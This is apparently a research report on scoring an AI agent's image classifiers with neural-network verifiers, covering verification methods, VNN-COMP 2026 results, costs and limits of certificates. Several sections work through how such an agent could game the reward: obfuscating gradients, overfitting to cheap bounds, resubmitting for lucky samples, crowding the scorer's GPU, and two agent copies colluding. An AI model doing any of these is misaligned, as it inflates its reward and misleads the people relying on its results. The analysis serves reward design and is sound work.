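To avoid trying every combination, solvers first let each d take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves an ordinary linear program, which *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) points out is easier and faster to solve. In the example, this program has a minimum of −0.25 at x = 0, where setting d = 0.5 for the second ReLU allows an output of 1 from an input of 0. A negative minimum is inconclusive, so the solver tries d = 0 and d = 1 for that ReLU separately. Both cases give a minimum of 0.25,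 which is positive, so the solver can stop.

The values of l and u affect how much branching a solver needs. If the only known limits on 2x were −10 and 10, the first linear program would give −2.25 instead of −0.25. Verifiers therefore compute tight limits for every ReLU beforehand and drop the binary variable for any ReLU that cannot switch within the ball. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) develops encodings that give better linear programs from the same limits, but notes that the simple encoding can be faster because it is smaller.

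Even so, the programs become very large. CNN-7, the seven-layer network used in most work on certified training, has about 230,000 ReLUs for a 32-by-32-pixel image.

### Linear bounds and branching on a GPU

CROWN bounds the margin from below without solving a linear program. It starts from the formula for the margin and works back towards the input, replacing each ReLU that can switch with a straight line. The line must never lie above the ReLU if the ReLU's coefficient is positive, and never below it if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over the ball is easy to find by setting each input value to whichever end of its range lowers the function.

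In the example, ReLU(x) has coefficient 1. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 stays at or below it. ReLU(2x) has coefficient −0.5, and the lowest straight line above it on [−1, 1] is x + 1. Therefore

y ≥ αx − 0.5 · (x + 1) + 0.25 = (α − 0.5) · x − 0.25.

The original CROWN sets α to 0 or 1, and either choice gives a minimum of −0.75, no better than the interval bound. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent and would find α = 0.5, which gives −0.25. This is the best bound available from replacing each ReLU with one line, and it equals the minimum of the linear program above.

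To close the remaining gap, the verifier uses branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is above zero, the photograph is robust.
2. Otherwise choose a ReLU that can switch and create two subproblems, one where it is on and one where it is off.
3. Bound each subproblem, discard those with a bound above zero and split the rest again.
4. Stop when no subproblems remain, when the search finds an adversarial example, or when time runs out.

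Splitting the example at x = 0 fixes whether each ReLU is on or off. On the left half both are off, so y = 0.25. On the right half both are on and their terms cancel, so the bound is again exactly 0.25. A verifier using interval bounds would need more splits, because its bound on a piece of the right half from a to b is 0.25 − (b − a). It would have to cut that half into at least five pieces to get every bound above zero.

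The method is complete because a network whose ReLUs are all fixed is linear, so the verifier can find its exact minimum. A mixed-integer solver searches a similar tree but usually solves a linear program for each subproblem on a CPU. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, bounds the subproblems by linear propagation, which suits a GPU. Li, Zhong and colleagues report in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) that the verifier can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once. The β refers to extra parameters that bring the conditions from step 2 into the bound. For smaller networks, the tool can also use a mixed-integer program based on *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017).

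A verifier can avoid many subproblems by choosing well which ReLU to split, or by using information about how the ReLUs depend on each other. In the example, if ReLU(x) is on then ReLU(2x) must be on too, so the verifier can skip any subproblem where ReLU(x) is on and ReLU(2x) is off. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) collects such implications by briefly testing each ReLU in both states. Adding this step to two leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, let them prove up to 34% more cases.

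### Why some cases stay out of reach

No improvement to complete verifiers is likely to make them fast in every case. Kaulen and colleagues cite two proofs, by Katz and colleagues (2017) and by Sälzer and Lange (2021), that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A known adversarial example is easy to check, but a method that could always quickly determine whether one exists would also make every other problem in NP quick to solve.

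The difficult part of such a proof is turning a known hard problem into a network. Take a logical formula in which every clause has the form "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true, so the sum over all clauses is 0 only if the formula is true. A second output can rule out fractional inputs, because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. If a verifier proves that no input between 0 and 1 makes both outputs 0, it has also proved that no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. No one knows a method that does this quickly for every formula, and most computer scientists think none exists.

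In branch and bound, each additional ReLU that can switch between active and inactive may double the number of subproblems. With 50 such ReLUs, there could be 2^50 subproblems, or about 10^15. Solving them all at a million per second would take about 36 years.

The theorem concerns the worst case and gives little information about typical networks. But a scorer has to handle whatever the agent builds, and no fixed time limit is enough for every submission. If a complete verifier reaches its limit before finishing, it stops without deciding whether the network is robust.

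### The 2026 competition

The best evidence on what current verifiers can handle comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organizers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout scored zero. The organizers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each of the 24 main benchmarks received 100.

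| Place | Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Cases settled, of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |

The same three tools led the smaller extended track. Vibecheck, whose code an AI system wrote, finished close behind a verifier that researchers have developed for years.

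The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
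| Tiny ImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network, and the verifier's perfect result on it is partly explained by cases that let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, but the verifier could not resolve almost two fifths of their cases, even at a radius of 1/255. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU is. The benchmark's designers had also removed most images that were easy to attack or easy to certify. An agent rewarded through such a verifier would have a reason to avoid transformers, whether or not they are vulnerable to attack.

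For a certified reward, the most relevant benchmark is Kaulen's, built from six networks trained with MTL-IBP, whose loss is a weighted average of an attack loss and an interval loss. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5%) reached the limit. These timeouts alone used about 832 hours, or almost five weeks. One wide network accounted for 1,433 of the timeouts, or 398 hours.

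The competition used 60 of these queries, chosen to include many slow ones. α,β-CROWN settled 38, Vibecheck settled 33, and no other tool settled more than 20.

### What a score costs

In Kaulen and colleagues' training study, the same verifier ran on an H100, a data-centre GPU. At ε = 2/255, it took an average of 47 seconds per image, including timeouts, for CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP and 7.4 seconds for those trained with plain IBP.

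For comparison, we can roughly estimate how long interval bounds and smoothing take. CNN-7 performs about 150 million multiplications per image. If the GPU can run it on 100,000 images per second, an interval pass takes about 0.00002 seconds per image, and smoothing with 100,000 samples takes one second.

| Scoring method, CIFAR-10, one GPU | Per image | 10,000 images | 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
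| Interval bounds | 0.00002 s | 0.2 s | 3 minutes |
| Smoothing, 100,000 samples | 1 s | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| Complete verifier, IBP networks | 7.4 s | 21 hours | 2.3 years |
| Complete verifier, MTL-IBP networks | 47 s | 132 hours | 15 years |

The estimate for smoothing is favourable because CNN-7 is small. Published smoothing systems use larger networks and have needed about 15 seconds per small photograph, which is in the same range as the complete verifier. Smoothing also certifies a different ball, so the rows show how much computation each method needs, not how valuable its certificates are.

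One thousand submissions may be too few, because reinforcement learning, where the reward changes the agent's own weights, can easily use 10,000. Scoring that many MTL-IBP networks would take 150 GPU-years, or about eight weeks on 1,000 GPUs. Scoring would also take far more computing time than building the networks. In one of Kaulen and colleagues' searches, training 300 networks and scoring them with a fast method took 237 hours, while verifying the ten most promising ones took 1,315 hours.

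These averages come from networks trained to be easy to verify. Other networks can take much longer to verify and earn almost no reward. With De Palma's adversarially trained "teacher", about 72% of images survived the attacks but got no certificate. On 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, a network like this would produce about 7,200 timeouts, which would take 2,000 GPU-hours. An agent early in its training would probably submit many such networks. The scorer therefore needs a limit on total time per submission, or a rule to stop when the first hundred or so images yield no certificates.

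The simplest way to reduce verification time is to shorten the time limit per image. When Kaulen and colleagues lowered it from 1,000 to 100 seconds, verifying the ten MTL-IBP networks took 208 hours instead of 1,311. Certified accuracies fell somewhat, but mostly the same networks remained the best.

### Attacks first, cheap bounds second

A complete verifier is wasted on a photograph that PGD can break in a second. The scorer can therefore run its methods in order of cost:

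1. Run the network once and discard the photographs it gets wrong.
2. Attack the rest and discard those with adversarial examples.
3. Try interval bounds, then CROWN, then α-CROWN.
4. Run branch and bound on whatever remains.

None of the shortcuts affects soundness. A photograph with an adversarial example could not have been certified anyway, and a sound bound above zero proves robustness regardless of how much compute it took. In the invented example with 1,000 photographs, the first two steps remove 400 before any verifier runs.

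SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, runs the first three steps, PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN, without any branching. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 1,551 cases, almost half as many as the winner. It settled 149 of 150 cases on a malware benchmark. On Kaulen's certified-training benchmark, it found 11 adversarial examples but proved none of the 60 cases robust.

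If an agent obfuscates the gradients, the initial PGD attack fails and more non-robust photographs reach the last step. The agent still earns nothing for them, but the scorer takes far longer to reject them.

The scorer could also omit branch and bound during training and use it only for the final reward. How well this works depends on the radius. For one published MTL-IBP configuration on CIFAR-10, bounds computed without branching certified 34.6% of images at 8/255, and a complete verifier certified 35.4%. At 2/255 the figures were 51.4% and 63.2%, so a scorer without branching would understate certified accuracy by almost 12 percentage points.

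CROWN might also rank networks in the wrong order. Kaulen and colleagues compared its ranking with the ranking by complete verification, using a correlation that is 1 when the two agree perfectly. At a radius of 8/255, the correlation was between 0.84 and 1 for all four training methods. At 2/255, it ranged from 0.33 for MTL-IBP to 0.85 for CROWN-IBP. Each correlation was computed from about ten networks that had already done well under fast bounds, and would probably be higher over all submissions. But at small radii, an agent near the top of the ranking would get a poor signal from CROWN, and could raise its reward by fitting its networks to CROWN without getting any new inputs certified by the complete verifier.

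### Scoring a sample

The scorer can also verify fewer photographs. If a network's certified accuracy is p, its score on n random photographs has a standard error of

√( p · (1 − p) / n ).

With p = 35% and n = 500, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. Computing the score for an MTL-IBP network takes about 6.6 hours at the average time above, instead of 132 hours. With the 100-second limit, it takes about one hour.

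A standard error of 2.1 points is small enough to tell a good network from a bad one, but many improvements in this field are smaller than that. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences above half a point as meaningful. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 9,100 photographs, almost the entire CIFAR-10 test set.

Comparing networks on the same sample is more precise. Suppose two networks both have a certified accuracy of 35% and get different verdicts on 10% of photographs. The difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.0 points on separate samples and 1.4 on a shared one. However, a fixed sample is easier to overfit, since the agent has only 500 photographs to learn about. Drawing a fresh sample for each submission avoids this, but lets an agent resubmit an unchanged network and hope for easier photographs. The best score from 150 tries would on average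 be 5 or 6 points too high.

Fresh samples seem better for reinforcement learning, because the errors largely average out over many submissions. That averaging doesn't happen when the scorer picks a single winner, so the leading candidates should go through a full verification on the sealed test set.

#### Sampling only the hard photographs

A scorer can estimate the score more precisely with the same computation by running the fast steps on every photograph and branch and bound on a sample of those left unsettled. Suppose that the fast steps settle 8,500 of 10,000 photographs, certifying 3,000 of them, and that branch and bound would certify 500 of the other 1,500. The full score is then 35%. A plain sample of 500 photographs would include about 75 of the unsettled ones and give a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Drawing 75 directly from the 1,500 and scaling up the result would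 reduce the standard error to 0.8 points.

However, the reward now includes photographs that no verifier has certified, so R(f) ≤ T(f), which holds exactly for the photographs in a plain sample, is no longer guaranteed. The scaled-up score is correct on average, but a lucky sample can put it above true robust accuracy. This risk seems acceptable during training but not for a final certificate.

### Timeouts and the networks they favour

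Counting a timeout as zero keeps the reward sound but makes it depend on speed as well as robustness. A proof that takes 999 seconds earns full credit, while one that takes 1,001 earns none.

An agent can respond to verifier time limits by building smaller networks, or networks with fewer ReLUs that switch. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that their shorter time limits favoured small models. In their benchmark, the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 timed out on 14.3% of images and the standard one on 6.6%. This difference is larger than the standard network's lead in certified accuracy, so the wide network may be more robust, even though the standard one would have earned an agent more reward.

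Verification speed can differ even between networks that compute the same function. ReluSplitter, a tool used for another competition benchmark, rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs can switch but every output stays the same. The two leading verifiers settled all 120 cases in that benchmark, but SuperSimple settled only 52. An agent would have a reason to do the reverse and rewrite its networks so that fewer ReLUs can switch. This is harmless, and even useful, because it lets the verifier certify robustness that it could not prove before.

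Kaulen and colleagues think the field should put more weight on verification that takes little compute, and less on certifying a few more images with longer time limits. A network that can be verified quickly is also easier for a buyer or regulator to check again. This preference becomes a problem when the agent gives up real robustness to make its network faster to verify. Kaulen and colleagues also found that a 100-second limit barely changed the ranking, but this may not hold for an agent, because nobody had optimized the networks they tested against that limit.

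Finally, a time limit in seconds makes the score depend on the machine. The same proof might finish on an idle GPU and time out on a busy one, so an agent could again gain by resubmitting an unchanged network. It could also gain by keeping its own jobs off a GPU it shares with the scorer. Limiting the number of subproblems instead of the seconds would remove most of this variation. The scorer would then need a separate cap on network size, because each subproblem takes longer on a larger network.

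## How far certified scores fall below real robustness

A verifier that runs out of time is only one reason why a certified score can be low. Three losses separate it from the score of an ideal defence:

- The network gets some photographs wrong before any attack, because training for verification has lowered its ordinary, or clean, accuracy.
- The network is robust on some photographs, but the verifier's method cannot prove it, however long it runs.
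- The verifier could find a proof, but reaches its time limit first.

A better or faster verifier would find the missing proofs, but it would not restore lost clean accuracy, which is a defect in the network itself.

### What the 2026 networks lose

We can measure these losses on the six MTL-IBP networks that Ladner and colleagues describe, because a complete verifier processed all 10,000 test images for each network. If the verifier neither certified an image nor timed out on it, the network either misclassified the image or has an adversarial example near it. The certified accuracy plus the share of timeouts is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy. TinyImageNet, the harder of the two test sets, has 200 classes of 64-by-64 images.

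| Test set and radius | Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out | True robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
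| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, timeouts are a serious problem, especially for the wide network. At 8/255 they hardly matter, but the standard CNN-7 misclassifies 42.8% of the photographs before any attack. Since both rows use the same architecture and training method, the larger radius seems to have lowered clean accuracy by about 26 points.

Developers can partly choose how much clean accuracy to give up. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues found that SABR was best when they prioritised clean accuracy and MTL-IBP was best when they prioritised certified accuracy. An agent rewarded only for certificates would always move towards networks that favour certified accuracy.

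### The distance to the best attacked accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and any stronger attacks found since. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 had an accuracy of 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. Its accuracy under attack is 38 points above the 35.49% that the verifier certified for the standard CNN-7.

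Very little of that difference is robustness that CNN-7 has but the verifier missed. Even if every timeout had ended in a proof, CNN-7 would have reached only 36.83%, and almost 37 points would remain. They have several possible causes:

- CNN-7 starts from a clean accuracy that is 36.5 points lower.
- It also loses more of what it gets right. The verifier certified 62% of the photographs that CNN-7 classifies correctly, while 79% of the leader's correct answers survive attack.
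- The leader is a much larger network, and its designers trained it on 300 million additional synthetic images.
- The 73.71% is an upper bound, so part of the difference may not exist.

Other networks trained on bounds show a similarly small gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. Entry 92 of 99 on the leaderboard, a five-layer network from 2020, has 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% certified accuracy. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports 51.78% accuracy under attack and 49.50% certified accuracy for a small IBP-trained network at a perturbation size of 2/255.

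The leader itself would probably have a certified score close to zero, because De Palma's adversarially trained "teacher", a far smaller network, was certified on only 1.2% of images even at a quarter of this radius. If the leader's 73.71% is roughly right, a certified score would miss almost all of its robustness.

The leaderboard also gives a rough idea of how much progress a certified reward would have missed. The best accuracy under attack has risen by about 30 points since 2018, when Mądry and colleagues published an adversarially trained network that scores 44.04%. Over a somewhat shorter period, certified accuracy rose from 32.24% (entry 92) to 35.49% (CNN-7).

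### What cheap bounds cannot prove

A scorer that uses only fast bounds during training also faces a theoretical limit. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied verifiers that replace each ReLU separately with a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, the smallest such region is a triangle. Salman and colleagues proved that no verifier of this kind, including CROWN, can give a tighter bound than the exact solution of the linear program built from these triangles.

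In the earlier example, y = ReLU(x) − 0.5 · ReLU(2x) + 0.25, α-CROWN reached the ceiling of −0.25, but the true minimum is 0.25.

Salman and colleagues computed the ceiling to find out whether it matters in practice, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives their results for two digit-classifying networks with the same architecture at ε = 0.1, converted from error rates to accuracies. The true values come from a complete verifier that was given an hour per image. It settled every case for the second network but not for the first.

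| Training | Clean | Attacked | True robust accuracy | Ceiling for triangle bounds | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 96.67% | 84.14% | 65.63% to 83.75% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| On a linear relaxation's bound | 95.91% | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

For the first network, even the best triangle bound gives a score at least 27 points below real robustness. For the second, the gap is less than 3 points because training had already adapted the network to such bounds. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that certified training may still work despite the barrier.

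#### Three points on a line

Interval bounds have a stricter limit. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider one-dimensional inputs, with alternating labels on the points −2, 0 and 2. A ReLU network with just one hidden layer can be perfectly robust here, giving the right label everywhere within distance 1 of each point, up to the boundaries where the regions touch. But they prove that for every ReLU network, whatever its shape or size, there is some radius below 1 at which IBP cannot certify all three points. The network's output has to rise and then fall, which requires opposing slopes that cancel, but IBP adds their effects.

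For networks with one hidden layer, the limit also applies at smaller radii. At radius α, IBP cannot certify any such network on 2/α + 5 or more alternating points (with 2/α rounded up). At α = 0.5, the threshold is nine points.

Mirman and colleagues argue that these results explain why certified accuracy is so far below clean accuracy, but this seems too strong. The three-point theorem concerns regions that touch, while photographs of different classes are generally much more than 16/255 apart. The theorem is also consistent with the earlier proof that IBP-certifiable networks can approximate any continuous function, because an approximation doesn't have to match the boundary exactly. Poor training probably explains more of the gap than these results do.

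#### Looking at several neurons together

Researchers have found relaxations tighter than the triangle. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relates each ReLU's output to all of that neuron's inputs, whereas the triangle uses only their weighted sum. Its fast algorithm proved more than the best possible triangle bound. Multi-neuron relaxations treat several ReLUs together. In the running example, the two outputs always satisfy ReLU(2x) = 2 · ReLU(x), so a joint region keeps this equation and gives the exact answer, 0.25.

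Tighter relaxations also let networks compute more functions while keeping their bounds exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that triangle bounds can be exact for convex functions of one input, where interval bounds fail. With two inputs, however, no ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers has exact triangle bounds. For the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, while a multi-neuron relaxation gives the true maximum of 1.

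Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that this approach has a ceiling too. Their example takes two inputs between −1 and 1 and works as follows:

1. The first layer and its ReLUs turn the inputs into two numbers, u₁ and u₂. The pair can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but whenever both numbers are positive their sum is at most 1.
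2. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is never below 1 for the pairs that can occur.
3. A convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1). The formula gives 0 there.

If the margin is this output minus 0.5, its true minimum is 0.5, but the relaxation cannot prove a lower bound above −0.5. Scaling up the last layer's weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Treating several layers jointly doesn't solve the problem either, because inserting enough layers that copy their input puts the two halves of the network too far apart to treat together. The proofs have also been formalized in Lean.

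Branch and bound still closes the gap between certified and real robustness. Mao and colleagues show that with the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation, branch and bound needs no more subproblems in the worst case than with a single-neuron relaxation, and sometimes exponentially fewer, though each subproblem takes more computation. They also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent network for which the layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. An agent can't use this to get certificates with little computation, because constructing the equivalent network requires already knowing the exact bounds.

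### Two submissions

Suppose an agent submits two classifiers. Classifier A has an attacked accuracy of 70% and a certified accuracy of 0%, while classifier B has an attacked accuracy of 45% and a certified accuracy of 35%. A reward based on certified accuracy gives B 0.35 and A 0.

True robust accuracy lies between 0% and 70% for A, and between 35% and 45% for B. Suppose B is at 40%, and A is at 60% if its designer trained it honestly and at 10% if it only masks gradients. Then A has the higher expected robust accuracy if the probability of honest training is above 60%. Someone who needs a guarantee would still choose B.

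Real pairs of this kind have turned out in different ways.

- B costs almost nothing. At ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained on PGD attacks, with 98.97% attacked accuracy and roughly 0% certified. An IBP-trained one had 98.27% and 98.26%. Preferring the second gives up at most 0.7 points of true robust accuracy. (The 0% rests on ten photographs with 1,000 seconds each. If they were a random sample, the certified share could still be as high as 26%.)
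- B is better. In the table from Salman and colleagues, the network trained on a bound has a true robust accuracy of 85.55%, and the adversarially trained one has at most 83.75%.
- A is probably much better. The RobustBench leader beats the CNN-7 at 8/255 unless adversarial examples exist for at least half of the photographs on which it survived. That seems unlikely for an adversarially trained network that has been a public target since 2024. CNN-7 is also wrong on over two fifths of ordinary photographs, so few people would deploy it.

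A certified reward therefore works best where certified training already produces good networks, which at present means small radii and simple images.

The reward may also discard useful intermediate steps. De Palma used a network like A as the teacher for a network like B, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does something similar. A search that keeps only the best-scoring network at each step would discard the teacher, although an agent could still train one privately and submit only the student.

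### Missed progress and false progress

An attack score can instead be higher than real robustness, and RobustBench records some clear examples. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds a step to a trained network that replaces internal values close to their average with the average, so small changes have no effect, much as with rounding. *MeanSparse* reported gains under both AutoAttack and a 50-step PGD attack. RobustBench's maintainers list lower figures from an attack that approximates the gradient of the added step. The last row covers a defence that instead adds a block that solves a differential equation. The stronger attack in that case reused adversarial examples made for the original network.

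| Addition and test set | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the leader, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

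An agent paid for AutoAttack accuracy would have kept all four additions, and all four seem to have made the network slightly less robust.

These false gains are between 1 and 5 points, compared with about 30 points of apparently real progress on the same leaderboard. On this record, a certified reward would have missed far more real progress than an attack reward would have wrongly rewarded false gains. But human researchers submitted these networks a few at a time, and an agent that tries hundreds of variants against one fixed attack would probably find more and larger false gains. RobustBench could also correct its figures when a better attack appeared, but in a training run the false rewards would already have changed the agent's weights by then.

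Certified rewards can also steer an agent badly, towards networks that are easy to verify but misclassify many photographs. This failure is easier to notice than a false gain, which looks like success until someone breaks the defence, because the low clean accuracy appears in the results. Missed progress therefore seems the safer error for an unsupervised agent, provided that people continue to develop networks like A by other means.

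### Combining the two scores

Let R be the certified accuracy and U the attacked accuracy. The obvious compromise is a weighted average,

(1 − w) · R + w · U.

With w = 0.2, A earns 14 points and B earns 37. A overtakes B only when w exceeds 0.58. But any positive w rewards an agent for spoiling gradients. At w = 0.2, an agent that raises U by 15 points without improving robustness gains 3 points of reward. It could lose up to 3.75 points of certified accuracy in the process without its total reward falling.

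Penalising the gap, with a reward of R − λ · (U − R), removes this incentive but rewards the agent for making the network misclassify photographs that survive attack without a proof. With λ = 0.5, B scores 35 − 5 = 30 points. If B misclassified all of those photographs, its reward would rise to 35, although it would be no more robust on any photograph and probably less robust. A minimum clean accuracy limits this only if the network is already close to the minimum.

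The scorer could also use two radii, rewarding certificates at 2/255 and survival under attack at 8/255. Verifiers do much better at the smaller radius, and the certificates rule out adversarial examples very close to the photograph. The certificates don't cover the rest of the larger ball, so the agent could still earn the second reward by making attacks fail there.

#### Using the gap to direct testing

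A more promising scheme rewards only R and uses U − R to decide what to test next. Out of 1,000 photographs, 700 survive the attacks without a proof under A, and 100 do under B. The scorer would run the verifier for longer on these photographs, then commission attacks designed for the particular network. A new certificate would raise the reward, while a new adversarial example would lower U and leave the reward unchanged, so an agent gains nothing directly by making attacks fail.

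An agent can still influence how testing time is divided. If submissions with larger gaps get more verification time, an agent can gain time by interfering with the attack on its own submission. Any extra certificates would be true, but other submissions might get less time. If a large gap instead brings unwelcome scrutiny or delay, the agent can shrink it by misclassifying the uncertified photographs. Using part of the testing time on randomly chosen submissions weakens both incentives, and a fixed limit on verification time per submission prevents one agent from using up the rest.

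This scheme still gives no reward for A if A is robust but cannot be proved so. The scorer could add a delayed bonus for photographs that survive the later attacks, which the agent would not have seen when it built the network. A second agent could supply those attacks and receive a reward for each adversarial example, since the scorer can check each one by running the network once. But the bonus would again depend on an upper bound on robustness, and the defending agent might predict the attacks, especially if both agents are copies of the same model. The agents might also cooperate, with the attacker stopping early to preserve the defender's bonus or the defender planting weaknesses for the attacker to find.

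Until such a bonus has survived serious attempts to game it, it seems better to archive networks like A without rewarding agents for them. People could investigate the most promising ones, and agents could use them as teachers for networks that do get certified.

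## What a certificate leaves out

Certified and attacked accuracy both refer to the same ball around each photograph. Real attackers can go outside that ball, where the certificate offers no protection. At large radii, some images inside the ball no longer show what the label says, and rewarding larger certificates can make this problem worse.

### Strong certificates for wrong labels

A change can be large in every norm and still be hard to notice. If an attacker darkens every value of a 32-by-32 photograph by 20 of its 255 brightness steps, people will still recognize the photograph easily, but the change has an l2 length of 4.3. Smoothing rarely certifies a radius of even half that length on such photographs.

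Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed the Shadow Attack to find changes of this kind. PGD keeps every change inside a fixed ball, whereas the Shadow Attack allows any size and subtracts penalties for changes that people would notice. For each wrong class, it looks for the change δ that maximizes

−L(x + δ, wrong class) − λ₁ · shift(δ) − λ₂ · rough(δ) − λ₃ · tint(δ).

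L is the loss, and the three penalties measure the average shift in each colour channel, how abruptly δ varies between neighbouring pixels, and how much δ differs between red, green and blue. The resulting δ is a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas. Against a smoothed classifier, the attack averages L over 400 noisy copies of the image to move the copies as a group into the wrong class.

The less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every photograph for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook. The table compares the average certified radius of unmodified photographs with that of the attacked, wrongly labelled ones.

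| Test set and noise level | Unmodified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels came with stronger certificates than the right ones. On ImageNet, they were only slightly stronger at the lowest noise level and not stronger at the other two. The attack tried only ten wrong classes on ImageNet, so trying more might produce larger certified radii.

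Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP. At 8/255, about 33% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images received a wrong label with a certificate, while about 28% of unmodified photographs received the right label with one. (At 2/255 the paper is inconsistent: its table implies a success rate of nearly half, and its text gives roughly 15%.)

The attacked swan's certificate is still valid, because the classifier labels every image within the certified radius a hook. The original photograph lies outside that radius, and neither image's certificate covers the other.

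The inequality R(f) ≤ T(f) also still holds, because the scorer certifies original photographs and has their correct labels. The danger comes after deployment, if a system certifies incoming images and treats a large radius as a sign that the label is right. *Breaking certified defenses* warns against this use. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) adds that a certificate holds only around the tested input, so its guarantee for new data is unclear.

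### When the ball contains another class

The definition of true robust accuracy assumes that the correct label is the same everywhere in the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that this assumption is false for handwritten digits at radii that researchers certify.

For each test digit, their program looked for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then moved the test image towards that digit, changing each pixel by at most ε. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class.

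| How the change was made | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| By the program | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 images for that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time, because many of the labels it kept, as the proof guaranteed, were now wrong. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

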